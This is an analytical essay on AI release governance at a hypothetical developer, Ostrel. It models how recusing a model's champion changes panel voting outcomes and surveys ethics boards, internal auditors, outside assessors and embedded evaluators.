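Suppose that the five members vote independently, that three approvals are enough to release a model, and that the final decider follows the panel. An independent reviewer approves an unsafe model with probability 0.3 and a safe one with probability 0.8. A champion always approves. These numbers are assumptions, since nobody has measured them in a real release review.

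When the champion votes, an unsafe model needs only two approvals from the other four members. The chance that none of them approves it is 0.7⁴, or 24.0%. The chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³, or 41.2%. In the remaining 34.8% of cases, the panel releases it. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

| Panel | Unsafe model released | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Champion votes, three approvals needed | 34.8% | 2.7% |
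| Champion leaves, seat stays empty, three needed | 8.4% | 18.1% |
| Independent replacement, three needed | 16.3% | 5.8% |
| Independent replacement, four needed | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| Independent replacement, all five needed | 0.2% | 67.2% |

Replacing the champion on the panel cuts the risk of releasing an unsafe model by about half but roughly doubles the risk of blocking a safe one. Leaving her seat empty makes an unsafe release even less likely, but the panel then blocks nearly one safe model in five.

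A member who always votes yes lowers the number of approvals needed from the other members by one. If Ostrel let the champion vote but required four approvals, it would get the same results as in the table's second row. With two champions on the panel, an unsafe model would need one approval from the other three members, and would get it 65.7% of the time. A developer should therefore check whether each panel member championed the model.

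### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold depends on how many unsafe models reach the panel and how much harm they could do. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are unsafe. With champions voting, the panel would release 3.5 unsafe models and delay 2.4 safe ones. Replacing the champions would change those numbers to 1.6 and 5.2, so the company would delay about one and a half more safe models for each unsafe release it prevented. Leaving the seats empty would change them to 0.8 and 16.3, so the company would delay about 14 more safe models for each further unsafe release it prevented.

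For most models, that would be too great a drawback. It might be acceptable for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, especially since Ostrel can reconsider a blocked model once it has better safeguards. Ostrel could therefore require three approvals for ordinary models and four for those in its highest danger category. It should set these numbers before training begins.

The threshold works as intended only if it applies to votes for releasing the model. Suppose instead that Ostrel released models automatically unless three members voted to stop them. If the champion left and her seat stayed empty, three of the remaining four would have to object to stop a release. An unsafe model would get through 34.8% of the time, the same as if she had stayed and voted for it. Under the rule, the company therefore does not release a model when the panel fails to reach a decision.

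Rosenbacke and colleagues use the example of a rocket launch, where every station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Under that rule, a panel of this kind would release almost no unsafe models but would also block two-thirds of the safe ones, as the table's last row shows. A launch controller can stop the countdown over a specific fault, which engineers then fix. A single veto suits questions about specific, fixable faults, such as whether the company has switched on the safeguards it tested. It suits an overall judgement of risk much less well, because competent reviewers will often disagree.

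The model also assumes that everyone on the panel is answering the same question. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and found that many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". If one reviewer thinks a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is acceptable and another doesn't, their votes may reflect that difference more than the test results.

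Repeated votes could undermine any of these thresholds. If Ostrel put the same unsafe model to the replacement panel three times, and each vote were independent, the chance of release would rise from 16.3% to 41.4%. Real reviewers would remember their earlier answers, so 41.4% overstates the risk, but the risk is still a good reason to require new evidence or changed safeguards before another vote.

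### What the champion's testimony is worth

Recusal could do little good if the panel lost the champion's knowledge. Without her account of how she trained the model and where its safeguards are weak, reviewers might miss a danger. Suppose this raised each reviewer's chance of approving an unsafe model from 0.3 to 0.4. The panel with an independent replacement would then release 31.7% of unsafe models instead of 16.3%, which is only slightly better than the 34.8% it would release with the champion voting.

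The case for recusal is even weaker if the champion is only mildly biased, as the research on escalation of commitment suggests. Her vote decides the outcome only when the other four split evenly, which happens with 26.5% of unsafe models. If she approved unsafe models half the time instead of always, the panel would release 21.6% of them. Replacing her would lower that by about five percentage points, but a rise from 0.30 to 0.34 in the other reviewers' chance of a wrongful approval would cancel the benefit. I think this is the strongest argument for the written case and answers, because a developer that excludes a champion without first collecting what she knows may make its decisions worse.

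Her presence during the discussion can also do harm. Suppose she abstains but stays in the room, and each of her colleagues becomes reluctant to contradict her, raising their chance of approving an unsafe model to 0.4. If the panel still needs three approvals from four voters, it releases 17.9% of unsafe models, compared with 8.4% if she leaves and her colleagues' judgement is unaffected. Having her answer the panel's questions in writing avoids most of this pressure.

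All these figures depend on the reviewers judging independently. If they all relied on the same flawed report, or all followed the head of testing, they would in effect cast a single vote. The panel would then release an unsafe model 30% of the time whether the champion voted, left or was replaced. Real panels will fall between that extreme and full independence. Ostrel can encourage independent judgement by asking each reviewer to write down an estimate of the risk before discussion starts.

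### Ethics boards

All of Ostrel's staff own shares, so the company may want outsiders to do some of the work the rule requires. An AI ethics board could make the release decision. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) considers a board that would oversee model releases, among other possible duties.

They distinguish boards inside a company from separate organisations that work for it under contract. An internal board can get information more easily, but senior managers can disband it. An external board can make decisions that bind the company by contract, although a company that ignored one would at worst be legally liable for breach of contract. The only board they found with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust, which funds the company that hires the board's members.

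An external board would be a good substitute for Ostrel's chief executive, since its members need not own shares. The contract could let the company's directors override the board. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an override should require the same majority among the directors as the ethics board had reached. But if the chief executive is also a director, he would have to stay out of that vote as well, or the override would give him back part of the decision.

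Two of their points fit a release decision less well. They would have members with a conflict of interest abstain, which could leave a champion in the room. They also warn that a high voting threshold can bias a board towards inaction. That is a danger when a board has to vote to stop something, but when it has to vote to release a model, inaction keeps the model from the public, and the downside is delay.

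Such boards have a discouraging record. Google shut down an outside advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. At Axon, which makes tasers, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations drew attention to the problem, but a board cannot review a product before it is announced if it learns of the product from the announcement. Ostrel would have to give an outside board access to Kite during training, and its members would need much more time than Axon's board had in its two official meetings a year.

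### Internal auditors

Internal auditors report to the board of directors rather than to executives. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that this would help directors who otherwise depend on executives for information. When an executive in charge of risk tells the board how dangerous a model is, the auditors tell the board how far to trust that account.

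Schuett observes that the people who develop a model often test it too, and that their wish to release it quickly may lead them, perhaps unconsciously, to play down worrying results. Auditors could sit in on discussions of those results and challenge biased interpretations. Recusal at the release stage would not address this problem, because the discussions happen months earlier and the champion needs to be there.

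Auditors could also check whether Ostrel followed the recusal rule. They should not decide who must step aside, since they would later have to audit their own decisions. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them, and of how a company makes decisions. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest, since auditors mostly need documents and interviews, and their findings stay current longest. But a company can have well-documented procedures and still be unsafe. Gomez and colleagues mention Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and procedures before a 2017 data breach but had not fixed known weaknesses.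 Similarly, an auditor could confirm that every champion at Ostrel had stepped aside even if the remaining reviewers relied on a worthless test.

Timing limits what auditors can do about a particular release. They usually examine high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major new model appears about every 110 days, so an annual audit might come after three releases. Gomez and colleagues also describe rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks, but they suggest using them when a company has already released a model without the required approvals, which is too late to prevent the release. Ostrel could ask an auditor to confirm a few simple facts before each launch, such as who voted and whether the final decider had signed her reasons.

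Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists. At Ostrel the chief auditor would probably own shares, so the specialists would add independence as well as skill.

### Outside assessors

Outside assessors could test the evidence the panel relies on and check whether the company followed its own rule. Homewood and colleagues focus on the second. They suggest that companies turn vague promises into specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. A recusal rule suits this approach because a reviewer can check whether the board named alternates before training ended and whether the champion left before the discussion.

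A company must also decide what happens when a reviewer finds a breach. Homewood and colleagues describe three possibilities: carry on regardless, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. Ostrel should treat recusal as a key area. If the chief executive approved a model when he should have recused himself, the approval would not count, and his substitute would have to make a new decision.

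Outside reviewers have conflicts of interest too. They may want to keep a large client or sell it other services. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between audit jobs and the industry, in either direction. It also recommends that auditors examine how a company makes safety decisions and give its board the full report, even if the public sees a shorter one.

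Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues do not think the top two levels are feasible yet. For now, an auditor could confirm from the minutes that Ostrel's research head left the meeting, but would find it much harder to learn whether she telephoned two of the reviewers the night before.

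Evaluators who work inside the company would be more likely to hear about such a call. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving outside evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees doing the same kind of work. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators.

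Charnock and colleagues focus on the risks of AI that developers use internally. A vote on public release may come too late to prevent these risks. Ostrel's engineers might work with Kite for months before the panel meets, while the research head decides what Kite may do. Evaluators inside the company could examine her decisions as she made them. Their pay should not depend on what they find. They would be free to publish unfavourable findings, but they could not stop a release.

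Under this proposal, evaluators would first report their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. That order works for a technical fault, which the employee can get fixed quickly. But Anthropic's officer also approves releases, so a finding that the company should not have released a model would go first to one of the people who approved it. Charnock and colleagues recognise that this employee may have reasons to play down difficult findings. Any complaint about a release decision or a missed recusal should go directly to directors who took no part in the decision.

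They would eventually like evaluators to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body, although developers may resist this while the arrangement is voluntary. Illinois' SB 315 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. If a developer wrote a recusal rule into that framework, the auditor might have to check whether its executives had obeyed it.
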